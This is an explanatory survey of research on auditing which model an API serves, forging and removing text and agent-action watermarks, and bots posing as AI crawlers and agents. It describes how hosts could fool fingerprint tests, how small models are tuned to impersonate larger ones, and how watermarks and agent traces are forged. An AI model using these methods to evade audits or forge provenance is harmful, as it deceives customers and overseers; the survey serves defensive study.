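This gives 5.1/10 for A and 0.1/10 for B, so a single "petrichor" favours A by 51 to 1. Each model's score is the product of its probabilities over all the questions.

Forty answers were enough to identify the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of trials, and 96 answers were enough in 98.4%. The candidates included recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. On one set of answers, this formula was right 92% of the time and Bruckner's distance measure 65%. The distance measure needs many answers to each question, but this set had only one per question.

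| Test | What it decides | Questions to the service | Result |
|---|---|---:|---|
| LLMmap | Which of 42 models | 8 | 95% right |
| Gao and colleagues | Same as a trusted copy or not | About 250 | Catches a median of 77% of altered models, with 5% false alarms |
| Bruckner | Same as the claimed model or not | About 120 or 600 | 10.6% or 7.3% errors of each kind |
| Parikh | Which of 94 models | 40 | 92.5% right |

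Parikh also audited 96 services on OpenRouter, each a particular host's version of one of 13 open models. The answers matched the advertised model in 92 cases. One exception was probably the right model with its reasoning switched off, and two remain unexplained. The fourth was sold as Llama 4 Maverick, but its answers matched Google's Gemma 4, and Maverick ranked 91st of the 94 candidate matches.

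Two other kinds of evidence supported the match. The service called itself Gemma 4 in two of three replies. It also charged for 20, 43 and 24 tokens on three test messages, the same as hosts of Gemma 4 did. Maverick splits text into tokens differently, and its other hosts charged for 15, 40 and 21 tokens on the same messages. The host told Parikh that it was serving Meta's official release of Maverick, but didn't explain the token counts. The service had disappeared from OpenRouter by 20 October.

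Token counts are a useful check because they don't depend on how a model writes. But the counts also include tokens from any hidden instructions, and *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) finds that models in the same family don't always share a token-count pattern. A host that expected the check could probably run the advertised model's token counter and report those numbers instead.

Matching answers don't prove that two models are the same, either. Bruckner and Parikh both found that Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own, answers much like Alibaba's open model Qwen3 235B. Parikh takes this as evidence that the two behave alike, not as proof that one came from the other.

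### What these tests miss

A host can make substitution harder to detect by sending only some requests to the cheaper model. If it substitutes a share q of its answers, the expected value of D in the two-sample test falls to q² times its value under full substitution, so substituting one answer in five leaves 4% of the signal. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues tried this with a quantized copy of a large Llama model. When 20% of the answers came from the copy, the test flagged the service about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag a service that substituted nothing. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) treats mixing as a separate problem and tries to estimate the share of substituted answers.

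Quantization is hard to detect even without mixing. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish a model's text from text by its quantized copy, but the classifiers were right only about half the time, the same as guessing. The two-sample test also did badly on smaller models in their experiments. It usually flagged a fully quantized service little more often than an honest one. This is much worse than the median that Gao and colleagues reported, and it is unclear why. Customers may lose little in quality, however. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its quantized copy scored 77.8%.

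Fixed questions have the same weakness as LIDAR's coding tasks, because a host can recognise them and send only those to the genuine model. Bruckner expects rewording to make them hard to recognise, since there are countless ways to ask for a random colour, but hasn't tested whether the fingerprint still works with reworded questions.

Tests can also wrongly reject honest hosts. Model Equality Testing rejected honest models 67% of the time when the host had added its own instruction, according to *AgentProv* (2026), a paper cited by Parikh that audits agents by comparing the tools they choose. Parikh's method is more robust, but a one-line instruction still lowered its accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points.

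Cai and colleagues report that word probabilities reveal more than text does, but that many services withhold these probabilities, which also vary somewhat with hardware and software. They see more promise in attested execution, in which the hardware provides evidence of which program it is running.

Developers also use secret questions to recognise their own models on other companies' servers. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) defeated ten such schemes, most of them almost completely, while keeping the models useful. These attacks help a model avoid recognition, which is different from impersonating another model.

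### A small model tuned to pass as a larger one

Jiahao Zhang, Xiuyu Li and Suhang Wang tested impersonation directly in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*. Their method, GhostPrint, tunes a small model so that a customer's test accepts it as a larger one. They assume that the provider controls the small model completely and knows how the test judges answers and what kind of questions it uses, but not which questions the customer will ask. They justify these assumptions by arguing that a credible audit has to publish its methods.

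The experiments used three pairs of models: Gemma 1.1 (2 billion parameters posing as 7 billion), Qwen2 (1.5 billion as 7 billion) and Phi-3 (3.8 billion as 14 billion). The paper's conclusion mentions four tests, but the experiments cover only three: LLMmap, Model Equality Testing, and a style classifier, based on the work of Mingjie Sun and colleagues, that chooses between the small model and the large one.

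| Pair | Test | Small model passes | Tuned model passes | Real larger model passes |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma | LLMmap | 12% | 95% | 92% |
| Gemma | Style classifier | 7% | 59% | 99% |
| Gemma | Model Equality Testing | 7% | 23% | 100% |
| Qwen2 | LLMmap | 4% | 76% | 81% |
| Qwen2 | Style classifier | 7% | 71% | 99% |
| Qwen2 | Model Equality Testing | 33% | 40% | 97% |
| Phi-3 | LLMmap | 6% | 80% | 91% |
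| Phi-3 | Style classifier | 29% | 64% | 77% |
| Phi-3 | Model Equality Testing | 43% | 60% | 97% |

On LLMmap, the tuned models passed almost as often as the real ones, and the tuned Gemma passed slightly more often. But the table overstates the imitators' success, because Zhang, Li and Wang made six tuned versions of each small model and report the best of the six for each test. The Gemma version that passed LLMmap 95% of the time passed the style classifier only 31% of the time and Model Equality Testing only 13%.

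The tests were also weaker than their designers intended. LLMmap judged each model on one question at a time instead of eight. Model Equality Testing had only ten answers to a single prompt, and with so few it accepted the untuned Phi-3 model 43% of the time, so tuning accounts for only part of the 60%. The researchers chose these small budgets to reflect what a customer could afford to do often. They write that Model Equality Testing rejected all the tuned models when it had 1,000 answers, but they also report an average result for one combined version of Phi-3 that would count as a pass.

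Posing as a model from another family was much harder on LLMmap, where Gemma passed as Qwen2 0% of the time and Qwen2 passed as Gemma 6% of the time. The style classifier accepted both impersonations more than 95% of the time, perhaps because it had only two possible answers.

Tuning hardly changed how well the small models did ordinary tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Gemma fell from 10.7% to 8.7%, Qwen2 rose from 55.4% to 55.8%, and Phi-3 fell from 80.4% to 78.0%. The larger models scored 49.6%, 72.9% and 85.5%. A customer who pays for a large model but is served a tuned small one therefore still gets the small model's performance.

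Zhang, Li and Wang call the attack cheap because it adjusts the small model with a compact add-on instead of retraining all of it, but they don't report how much money or computing time it took. They found that the larger model's written answers were nearly as useful for tuning as its word probabilities, so a reseller might be able to imitate a commercial model by buying its answers.

### Why a narrow test is easier to fool

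The paper also includes three mathematical results about when imitation can work. A language model processes a question by repeatedly multiplying lists of numbers by matrices of weights. In the analysis, R is the difference between one matrix in the large model and the corresponding matrix in the small model. The provider may add only an update of limited *rank* to the small model's matrix. Rank is the number of independent directions in which a matrix can change its output.

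The first result is that a limited update can't copy the larger model everywhere. Suppose the large matrix has rank k₁, the small one has a lower rank k₂, and the update has rank r, which is less than k₁ − k₂. Then

total squared difference left ≥ (k₁ − k₂ − r) × s²

where s is the smallest factor, other than zero, by which R stretches an input in any of its main directions. With ranks of 100 and 60 and an update of rank 10, at least 30 directions remain uncorrected. A customer who could test every possible input would find them.

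The second result concerns a narrow set of questions. Let λ₁ be how much the questions vary in the direction where they vary most, λ₂ how much they vary in the next direction, and so on. With the best update of rank r,

average squared error ≤ m² × (λᵣ₊₁ + λᵣ₊₂ + …)

where m is the largest factor by which R stretches any input. If the questions vary in only r directions, everything in the brackets is zero and the update can copy the large matrix perfectly on all of them. LLMmap's questions resemble one another, which may be why GhostPrint did so well against it.

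The third result concerns a weak classifier. If the classifier looks at the matrix's output through a matrix C of its own, the largest error it can see after the best update is

σᵣ₊₁(CᵀR)

which is the (r + 1)-th largest factor by which the combined matrix CᵀR stretches an input. If C responds to no more than r directions, this factor is zero. The provider can then correct the difference in just those directions and leave the rest as it is, and the classifier will notice nothing.

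These theorems are about one matrix, but a model has many, separated by nonlinear steps. Small errors in one layer can grow or cancel out in later ones, and each word the model writes affects the next. Two models with very different weights can give the same answers, so the first result doesn't prove that a small model can't behave like a large one. The other two results don't prove that it can pass a real test, because a customer's classifier works on finished text, not the output of a matrix. The small model may also lack a corresponding matrix, since it often has fewer layers. The theorems are best read as an explanation of why narrow questions and simple classifiers are risky, and the experiments are better evidence of how risky they are.

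### New questions against new training

GhostPrint's weaker versions show that a customer can catch more impersonators by asking a kind of question they weren't tuned on. When Zhang, Li and Wang tuned the small models on general chat questions and tested them with LLMmap, the pass rate never exceeded 35%. When they tuned the models on LLMmap's own kind of question, it was 74% to 95%. Tuning on the same kind of question as the test didn't always work best, though. The style classifier uses chat questions, but the Qwen2 and Phi-3 versions that did best on it were tuned on LLMmap's kind.

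A new question costs the customer very little. Parikh's audit took 36,918 calls and cost $7.20. Random sets of 40 questions identified the right model 89% to 94% of the time, so the result didn't depend much on which questions were used. Parikh therefore suggests keeping a secret reserve of questions and rotating them, but hasn't tested this against an imitator. The reserve would need regular additions, since the provider can train on any question it has seen. Each addition forces the provider to fit more questions into its limited update or pay for a larger one.

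Bruckner argues that a provider who could match a model's answers to any simple everyday question would in effect be running that model. This seems too optimistic. Choosing colours and cities in the same proportions as that model takes little ability, so a small model could plausibly learn to do it and still be much worse at the work the customer is paying for.

Providers can also keep adapting to new tests. In what Zhang, Li and Wang call the continual setting, the provider faces the three tests one after another and adds an update for each while keeping the earlier ones. The combined models passed LLMmap 77% to 86% of the time and the style classifier 51% to 58% of the time, so learning a new test didn't erase much of the earlier learning. But each time, the provider knew what kind of questions the new test would use. The experiment shows that an imitator can keep up with three published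 tests, but it doesn't show how well an imitator would do if it had to guess the kind of questions.

Hard questions with checkable answers may be the most difficult test to train a small model to pass, because the provider would have to make the model better at answering them. By a rough calculation from the GSM8K scores, a tester could distinguish the tuned Gemma from the real larger model with about fifteen new problems of that kind, with less than a 5% chance of mistaking either model for the other. For Phi-3, whose two sizes are much closer in ability, the tester would need nearly 300. The problems have to be new, or the provider could recognise them and pass them to the real model.

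## Watermarks in text and in actions, and their forgery

Anyone can ask a model for a random colour and train another model to give the same answers. A watermark should be harder to copy because the owner uses a secret key to nudge the model towards certain choices, and someone without the key shouldn't be able to tell which ones. But forgers have often succeeded without the key, because marked output reveals part of the pattern and because a genuine mark can survive edits that change what a text says.

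### Favouring green words

Most attacks on text watermarks have targeted the green-list mark, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023. Before the model picks each token, a program combines a secret key with the previous token (or the previous few) and uses the result to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token, so the model is more likely to pick one. The lists change seemingly at random with each token, so a reader sees ordinary prose.

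The bonus for green tokens has more effect when the model has several plausible next words. Suppose green tokens hold 25% of the probability at some point in a text. A bonus of 2 multiplies their odds by e², or about 7.4, which raises their share to 71%. But if only one word makes sense, the model will write it whether or not it is green. Short factual answers and code therefore tend to carry a weaker watermark than essays.

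The detector doesn't need the model. It uses the key to rebuild the lists and counts the green tokens. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks*, give the usual score:

z = (G − gT) / √(Tg(1 − g))

Here T is the number of tokens, G is how many of them are green, and g is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Unmarked text should contain about gT green tokens, and z measures how many standard deviations the count is above that. The usual threshold is 4, which unmarked text would exceed by chance about three times in 100,000.

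With 200 tokens and g at 0.25, about 50 green tokens are expected by chance. If the text has 100, z is 50/6.12, or 8.2. Changing three one-token words can remove up to six green tokens, because each changed word also determines the green list for the next token. That leaves 94 green tokens and a z of 7.2, still far above the threshold of 4. The text would have to lose 26 green tokens to fall below the threshold, but changing a single "always" to "never" can reverse its meaning.

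### Small edits to a genuine text

Designers want watermarks to survive editing so that a student, say, can't remove one by swapping a few words. The same tolerance helps someone who wants to attribute false statements to a company. In *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 change one or two words in texts that Llama 2 had written with a green-list watermark, to make them inaccurate or reverse their meaning. Of the edited texts, 94.17% still had z-scores above 4. The researchers read 100 of them and judged 92 to be both fluent and wrong. One passage about Alan Turing kept its z-score of 5.98 after edits that made him an American born in 1950.

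This forger needs only one watermarked text and doesn't have to know the key. In a cruder test, Pang and colleagues inserted toxic words at random positions in watermarked text. A typical 200-token text could take about 40 of them and still be detected as watermarked, and more robust watermarks tolerated more insertions. These experiments used models that are now old, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on the model.

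A valid mark therefore shows that a process using the key contributed to the text, unless someone has learned to imitate that process. It doesn't show that the owner's model made the statements in the final version. Nor does it necessarily identify the model, since a company can use one key for several. (A signature on a web request, by contrast, covers exactly the content that the key holder signed.)

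### Learning which words are green

Small edits leave most of the original text in place. To mark an entirely new text, a forger has to learn which words the key makes more likely. Gu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, trained Llama 2 on 640,000 samples of its own marked output, each 256 tokens long. The trained model then wrote marked text without the key or the program that applies the watermark.

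The table shows how well this worked with a bonus of 2. The p-value is the probability that unmarked text would score at least as high, so smaller values mean a stronger mark. Unmarked text has a median p-value of 0.5, and a z-score of 4 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00003.

| What determines the green list | Median p-value, genuine mark | Median p-value, learned mark |
|---|---:|---:|
| The key alone | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
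| The key and one previous token | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| The key and two previous tokens | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1 |

A list that never changes is easy to learn. Making it depend on two previous tokens gives the forger far more lists to learn, and the forger's typical text would fail any reasonable test. This protection isn't permanent, because the learned marks were still getting stronger as the researchers added training data. Using two previous tokens also makes the genuine mark more fragile, since each changed word can affect three tokens.

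Gu and colleagues also tried a forgery that could damage a company's reputation. They trained a less careful model on watermarked answers from a chat version of Llama 2 that had refused every harmful request in their test. The less careful model answered 71% of those requests, and the median p-value of its answers was 0.002. That is a z-score of roughly 2.9, so most of the answers would have fallen below a detection threshold of 4, even though the typical answer was nearly 600 tokens long. The researchers nevertheless advise using watermarks only to detect that some language model wrote a text, not to blame a particular model.

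A forger doesn't need a large collection of samples if a public detector reports its score. Pang and colleagues found that such a forger can steer new text past the detection threshold with about three queries per token, succeeding 98% of the time against two marks and 85% against a third. Their defence adds noise to the score. The noise depends on the text and a secret, so resubmitting the same text gives the same score and the forger can't average the noise away. Against the green-list mark, this defence cut the forger's success to zero and lowered the detector's accuracy only from 98.2% to 97.2%. A forger who changed several words between queries might still succeed, but would need many more queries.

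Using several watermark keys makes impersonation harder but evasion easier. With one key, an impersonation attack that estimated the green lists from 2.2 million tokens succeeded 91% of the time. Its success rate fell to 13% with three keys and to nearly zero with more than seven. But different keys favour different words, so someone who asks for the same continuation repeatedly can average out the marks and write unmarked text. This worked 36% of the time with three keys and more than 97% of the time with more than seven.

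### Forgery in 2026

More recently, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkSec*, compared two methods of forging the green-list mark on Llama 3.1 8B, with four combinations of settings and 100 forged texts for each. They aimed to set the detector to accept 1% of unmarked text, but in these runs it accepted no unmarked text.

The detector accepted 98% to 100% of forgeries made with a method called DE-MARK, but only 56% to 80% of genuinely marked texts. The forgeries probably did better because the forger could favour green words more heavily than a provider that has to keep its customers satisfied. Consistent with this, the success rate fell to between 47% and 64% when forgeries also had to score at least 3 out of 5 for quality from an automatic judge.

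DE-MARK needs the watermarked model's word probabilities, which many services withhold, as Cai and colleagues noted in their work on auditing. Each run recorded about 20,000 token queries and took 11 to 12 hours to produce 100 texts. That is slow, but a single forged text may be enough to frame a company.

The second method estimates the green lists from a corpus collected in advance, and the detector accepted at most 1% of its forgeries. But Pang and colleagues had reported 91% success for what appears to be the same approach. Different settings may explain the gap, so the near-zero result is weak evidence that the approach no longer works.

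*MarkSec* mainly tested watermark removal, and forgery was only a small part of it. In one test, a language model rewrote texts carrying SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind. The rewriting removed the mark from 178 of the 192 texts in which the detector had found it, and 170 of those rewrites were of acceptable quality. The test used a public implementation of SynthID, and a company's own version might behave differently. Still, a missing watermark is poor evidence that a text did not come from a model that adds one.

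### Traces of a learned forgery

A forger that learns from samples can pick green words more reliably after common phrases than after rare ones, because it has seen many watermarked continuations of the common phrases and has to guess after the rare ones. The genuine program has the key, so it favours green words equally after both. Gloaguen and colleagues used this difference to test for forgery in texts that the ordinary detector has already accepted.

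The test measures S, the correlation between whether each token is green and how common its word combination is in a large body of text. In the simplest case, √T × S, where T is the number of tokens, behaves like a z-score for genuinely marked text. If S is 0.05, this score is 1.1 for 500 tokens, which could easily be chance, and 2.7 for 3,000 tokens, which probably isn't.

Genuine text can show some correlation too, because a common phrase often has only one sensible continuation and the bonus then has little effect. To allow for this, the owner gives the model the first 25 tokens of the suspect text, has it write a new continuation, and compares the two correlations. With false alarms held to about 1%, the test caught the following shares of forgeries, depending on the method of forgery and the settings:

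| Length of text | Forgeries caught |
|---:|---:|
| 500 tokens | 16–62% |
| 1,000 tokens | 37–93% |
| 2,000 tokens | 73–100% |
| 3,000 tokens | 91–100% |

The owner can reach 3,000 tokens by pooling short texts known to come from the same source, but has to run the model again for every suspect text.

Both forgery methods in these experiments learned from a fixed set of samples. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that a forger who learns the lists adaptively may not leave the same traces. DE-MARK, which queries the marked model about particular tokens, might therefore be harder to catch. The test also isn't meant to catch small edits, because a text with two changed words keeps nearly all of its genuine mark and contains almost no learned pattern to find.

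### A signature inside the text

By contrast, a cryptographic signature should fail when anyone changes the text. *Bileve* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2024) starts with a scheme that hides such a signature in the words. The model writes 44 tokens normally. The owner signs a digest of them with a private key, producing 256 bits, and each of the next 256 tokens carries one bit. To choose each of these tokens, the program goes down the list of likely tokens and takes the first one that a public formula maps to the required bit.

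This plain signature is too fragile for most purposes. After random edits to 10% of the tokens, it identified none of the texts. Bileve therefore adds a statistical mark by making the program's ranking of tokens depend slightly on a sequence of random numbers. After the same edits, Bileve still recognised 99.8% to 99.9% of the texts as the model's, with no false alarms. A broken signature alongside an intact statistical mark indicates that the model wrote the text and someone later changed it, which the green-list mark can't show.

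The signature protects some words more than others. Any change to the first 44 tokens breaks it, but a replacement among the other 256 has about an even chance of carrying the same bit as the original, so an edit to one or two words can leave the signature valid. Bileve can then test the statistical mark in each part of the text, and in the one case Zhou and colleagues show, the altered part stood out. They support their claims about resisting changes of meaning with examples like this, not with success rates.

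Another weakness of the statistical mark is that a dishonest checker could presumably forge it. Checking the mark requires the sequence of random numbers that the program used to plant it, so Bileve gives checkers that sequence. A checker could use it to write new text that matches the sequence but has no valid signature, and Bileve would then report the text as the model's work, altered by someone else. The signature doesn't have this problem, since only the owner has the private key.

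Forcing so many tokens to carry a bit affects the writing. Bileve's text had higher perplexity than text with a comparison watermark, meaning it was less predictable to a larger model, which is often a sign of less natural prose. GPT-4 Turbo gave both the same average quality score, although individual scores varied widely. One signature also takes 300 tokens, so it can't fit in a short reply.

### Two marks that come apart

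Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *DualGuard*, tried to detect harmful edits without a signature. They trained a small network to produce two marks from the recent text. The marks nearly agree when the text is harmless and differ when it is malicious. As the model writes, the program normally adds the first mark, but it switches to the second if the model itself starts producing malicious text.

The detector compares the two watermarks, and if they differ strongly, the text is probably malicious. It then checks whether the malicious passages carry the second watermark. If they do, the model probably wrote them; otherwise, someone probably added them to a harmless text.

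In tests where another model inserted harmful content into watermarked text, DualGuard detected the changes with an average AUROC of 0.934, while the other watermarks stayed near the chance level of 0.5. The comparison favours DualGuard because the other watermarks were not designed for this task. At a 5% false alarm rate, DualGuard caught between 26% and 78% of the altered texts, depending on the model and the type of text. Its AUROC was somewhat lower, at 0.868, for telling whether the original model or an attacker had written the harmful content.

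These results are limited to altered texts that a separate classifier judged malicious, because the researchers left the others out of the test. A wrong birth date or a reversed medical finding may not look malicious, and nothing would then make DualGuard's two marks differ. DualGuard might well miss Pang and colleagues' edits to the Turing passage.

The effect on the model's work was mixed. Scores fell by an average of 0.43 points across four kinds of task. Summarising fell further, from 22.0 to 19.6, but a gain of 2.5 points on short factual questions, which may be noise, offset that drop in the average.

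### Marking an agent's choices

An owner can also plant a mark in an agent's actions. An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents*, explain why a text mark isn't enough. Writing out a tool call takes many tokens, and favouring green ones mostly affects the wording, not the choice of tool. Outsiders also often can't see the tokens. A survey they cite found that about 24 of 29 commercial agent platforms showed only the final actions.

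Their method, SeqWM, works when an agent has more than one reasonable next step. Suppose an agent needs to find a customer's order and is equally likely to search by email address or by order number. A program combines the secret key with the agent's most recent actions and uses the result to pick a random subset of the available actions. It repeats this several times to get m subsets, then changes the probability of each action b:

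P′(b) = P(b) × exp(γ × s(b)/m) / Z

Here s(b) is the number of subsets that contain the action, γ sets the strength of the mark, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. In an example with four subsets and a γ of 2, searching by email is in three of the subsets and searching by number is in one. The mark then raises the probability of the email search from 50% to 73%. If the agent had been 99% likely to search by number, the probability of an email search would rise only from 1% to 2.7%. As with text, the mark has little effect when one choice is clearly better.

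The detector checks a trace one action at a time. For each one, it rebuilds the subsets from the key and the preceding actions and counts how many contain the action the agent took. The trace's score is the sum of these counts. The detector then repeats the calculation with many random wrong keys. If one wrong key in a hundred scores as high as the real one, the p-value is about 0.01. This comparison doesn't assume that the actions are independent.

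The detector also doesn't need to know where in the task an action occurred. An earlier mark, Agent Guide, tied each subset to a step number, so deleting one entry from a log put every later entry out of line. SeqWM loses only the checks that involve a deleted action. If w is the number of previous actions that determine the subsets, deleting d actions lowers the score by at most

d × (w + 1) × m

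With w = 1 and four subsets, deleting three actions from a 60-action trace lowers the score by at most 24 of a possible 236 points. A text watermark can survive three changed words for the same reason.

Another scheme, *AgentMark* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), hides an identifying number in the agent's choices without changing the probability of each action. AGENTWM favours certain sequences of tool calls over others that have the same effect. All of these schemes require the owner to control how the agent picks its actions.

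### Renamed tools and missing steps

Someone who copies an agent's traces can rename its tools as well as delete steps. In *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking*, Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested both changes on 600 runs by each of five small open models, using tasks that call online services. They compared a SeqWM-style mark, which uses the exact name of each action, with their own version, which groups actions with similar meanings and marks the choice of group. The table shows how often the detector found the mark at a 1% false-alarm rate.

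| Change to the traces | Exact actions | Groups of similar actions |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 100% | 71–84% |
| Tools renamed | 5–17% | 49–66% |
| 30% of steps deleted | 81–93% | 45–59% |
| Both | 3–8% | 21–34% |

Each case pooled 20 runs, so these rates don't show how well the detector would do with a single task. In a household text game, where Ji and colleagues pooled only three episodes, their version detected the mark 92% to 97% of the time after renaming, while the exact version almost never did. Longer messages need more evidence, and they estimate that recovering a 128-bit identifying number takes at least 422 steps, or about 42 tasks of ten steps each.

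This limit affected AgentMark in the same study. Only 23 of the 30 sets of runs had enough free choices to carry a 64-bit number, which capped detection at 77%. Renaming the tools reduced detection to zero. With a 16-bit number, detection was 97% before renaming and 63% after. The comparison isn't exact, because correctly recovering a 64-bit number is much stronger evidence than passing a test with 1% false alarms.

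Ji and colleagues also rebuilt AGENTWM from its description, since its code wasn't public. Renaming the tools cut its detection rate from nearly 100% to at most 5%. The rate returned to between 97% and 100% when the detector first matched each renamed tool to the most similar tool on the owner's list, well above the 49% to 66% they got by marking groups. Matching worked even when their version of AGENTWM was equivalent to a mark on exact actions. An owner with a list of the original tools may therefore do better by keeping the exact mark and adding the matching step.

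The effect on the agent's work is less clear. An and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both report that their marks preserve performance. In Ji and colleagues' tests, the marked agent made the unmarked agent's top-ranked choice 72% to 83% of the time with online services and 56% to 70% of the time in the household game. A different choice may be just as good, but the researchers didn't run the service calls, so these figures don't show how many tasks the marked agent would have completed.

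### Forged traces

Ji and colleagues write that earlier work on agent watermarks tested only removal, although Rahaman and colleagues' study of a session-bound watermark also counted forged logs. In Ji and colleagues' own experiments, the results depended heavily on whether the forger made up new actions or copied genuine ones.

When the groups of similar actions were public, a forger who had seen one marked run could work out which groups the key favoured and choose new actions from them. The detector accepted all these forgeries. Ji and colleagues then used the secret key to form the groups, so the forger couldn't tell where a new action belonged. The detector accepted 21% of these forgeries, and 1.2% when the groups were finer, which is about the same as the rate for unmarked traces. The acceptance rate was at most 9.2% with other tasks and other ways of measuring similarity.

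A secret grouping doesn't help if the forger copies actions that the real agent took. Copying single steps and shuffling them failed completely, because the mark depends on the order. Copying longer stretches worked better. The detector accepted 44% of forged traces when three quarters of the trace came from the real agent, 12% when half did, and 4% when a quarter did. If the attempts are independent, a forger who can submit three traces that are each three-quarters copied has an 82% chance of getting at least one accepted.

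The most successful forgeries joined pairs of consecutive actions from genuine runs to make new sequences. The detector accepted 76% to 98% of these, depending on the model, compared with 88% to 98% of the owner's genuine traces. Making the mark depend on more previous actions didn't solve the problem, because a forger who knew about the change could copy longer pieces. When the mark depended on five previous actions, the detector still accepted 73% of forgeries. The longer history also made the mark less likely to survive deleted steps.

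Ji and colleagues did not test whether the stitched sequences would run. Many would probably fail on a live system, because an agent that looks up an order and then issues a refund has to use the right order number and respond to what the service returns. Forged sequences could still pass in a log file that someone submits as evidence. Comparing the file with the owner's records may expose long copied passages, but Ji and colleagues consider separating genuine from forged parts an unsolved problem.

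## Impersonation on live websites, and signed requests

Most of the impostors that security companies have reported on live websites put another program's name in the user-agent string and otherwise behaved like ordinary attack scripts. This is much easier than forging an agent's watermark, which takes careful work. The companies sell protection against such traffic, so they benefit when it looks alarming, and they can count only the impostors they catch.

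### Scanners named after AI crawlers

AI companies run crawlers that collect web pages for training and search. Many sites admit these crawlers by name because they want to appear in chatbots' answers, which gives other bots a reason to copy the names.

*Threat Actors Are Posing as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek*, from GreyNoise, which sells threat intelligence and blocklists, describes scanners that used crawler names while looking for files containing passwords and keys. Markovic (2026), in *Threat actors are posing as AI crawlers to hunt for exposed credentials*, gives the evidence. Between 28 July and 23 August, requests using six crawler names belonging to four companies came from the same 824 addresses, in volumes within 0.2% of one another. All six shared one client fingerprint, a code for how a program forms its web requests. Over 90 days, requests with that fingerprint had used more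 than 1,500 different user-agent strings, most of them naming ordinary browsers.

None of the 824 addresses fell within the ranges that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Amazon publish for their crawlers. The scanners also requested credential files, which Anthropic's real crawler never did. They never requested robots.txt, the file that sets out a site's rules for crawlers, although the real crawler requested it more often than any other file. GreyNoise published the addresses so that site owners could repeat the check, which makes this one of the better-supported vendor reports. GreyNoise couldn't tell whether any site had sent the scanners a file.

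hrbrmstr (2026), in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, reports a similar case from a small set of honeypots, machines set up to attract attackers. They offered fake cloud credentials that raised an alarm when anyone used them. Six Google Cloud machines visited over six days, working through between 43 and 473 false names per run. In one case, the thief tried stolen credentials on Amazon's AI service within ten seconds. Every run used the name of xAI's GrokBot, but a single address lookup was enough to show that the requests came from Google's cloud. An innocent visitor has no reason to use a planted credential, so there is little doubt that these visits were hostile. It is less clear who was behind them, and hrbrmstr couldn't tell whether the machines belonged to one person or to several people sharing tools.

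Other companies report the same kind of scanning. Cequence's *AI Agent Impersonation* describes one actor that posed as 32 AI bots across 48% of affected organisations. Ahmed (2026), in *Hackers Impersonate 32 AI Bots to Hunt for Exposed Credentials*, reports that the actor was looking for passwords, private keys and cloud configuration files. Fastly's *AI Bot Cosplay* counts more than 6 million requests from scanners posing as AI crawlers. Some of these reports may describe the same campaigns, so adding their totals could count the same activity twice.

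Impersonators can still account for only a small share of the requests made under a bot's name. TechIntelPro reports that in early 2026 DataDome, another seller of bot protection, found that PerplexityBot had the highest rate of impersonation, at nearly 2.4% of requests.

These cases provide little evidence about skilled imitation. The scanners mostly copied crawlers, which fetch pages and make few of the choices that behavioural fingerprinting measures. They didn't copy even easy habits such as asking for robots.txt, which would have taken one extra request per site.

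### A false agent and a disguised one

In November, Cequence reported that attackers had used the name of a widely used agent that acts for consumers. Pogorelec (2026), in *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*, describes 414,210 visits to an online marketplace under that name during one week in October. Every visit went to the sign-in page and ended in errors, as the attackers tried stolen usernames and passwords in bulk.

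Genuine agents behave very differently. In a sample of 281,627 agent visits across five industries that month, 85% consisted of reading pages or comparing products. The site owner could notice the difference without a trained classifier, because hundreds of thousands of visits that consist only of failed sign-ins are suspicious whichever agent they claim to come from.

There were about one and a half times as many false visits as genuine agent visits counted by Cequence in those industries that week, so about 60% of the visits under agents' names were false. In DataDome's figures for PerplexityBot, 2.4% were false. The probability that a name is genuine therefore depends heavily on the site, the week and the name, and a site owner can't safely use a rate from someone else's data.

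Radware's *The AI Identity Dilemma* explains why attackers might impersonate an agent rather than a crawler. A crawler only needs to read a site, but an agent that fills in forms needs permission to submit data. An attacker who uses ChatGPT's name and connects from home IP addresses may get the same permission. Radware, which sells bot protection, calls this simple, but it should fail on any site that checks the visitor's address or signature as well as the name.

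Cequence's other main case was a real agent that presented itself as an ordinary desktop browser. Its traffic appeared on a large telecom carrier's sites in September, the day after a consumer platform launched a personal agent. Within three weeks the traffic grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The agent signed in, passed the carrier's extra login checks, reviewed bills and put devices in shopping carts.

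A browser update exposed this traffic. The carrier's customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version, while this traffic went from almost none to about 98% in roughly 48 hours. An operator that manages thousands of browsers in the cloud can easily update them all at once, unlike ordinary customers. The carrier could see the pattern only by grouping many visits and watching them over several days, and the operator could probably have hidden it by spreading the update over two weeks.

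The jump is good evidence that one operator controlled the browsers, but it doesn't identify the operator or the model. The launch date is the main clue to the operator. The description fits Meta's Muse, which became available in September. *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Muse appears on networks as a Chrome browser, but Pogorelec doesn't name the agent. The browser name doesn't show an intention to deceive, since many agents send one by default. Cequence scored more than 270,000 of the agent's transactions as automated but not malicious, and the traffic continued under monitoring.

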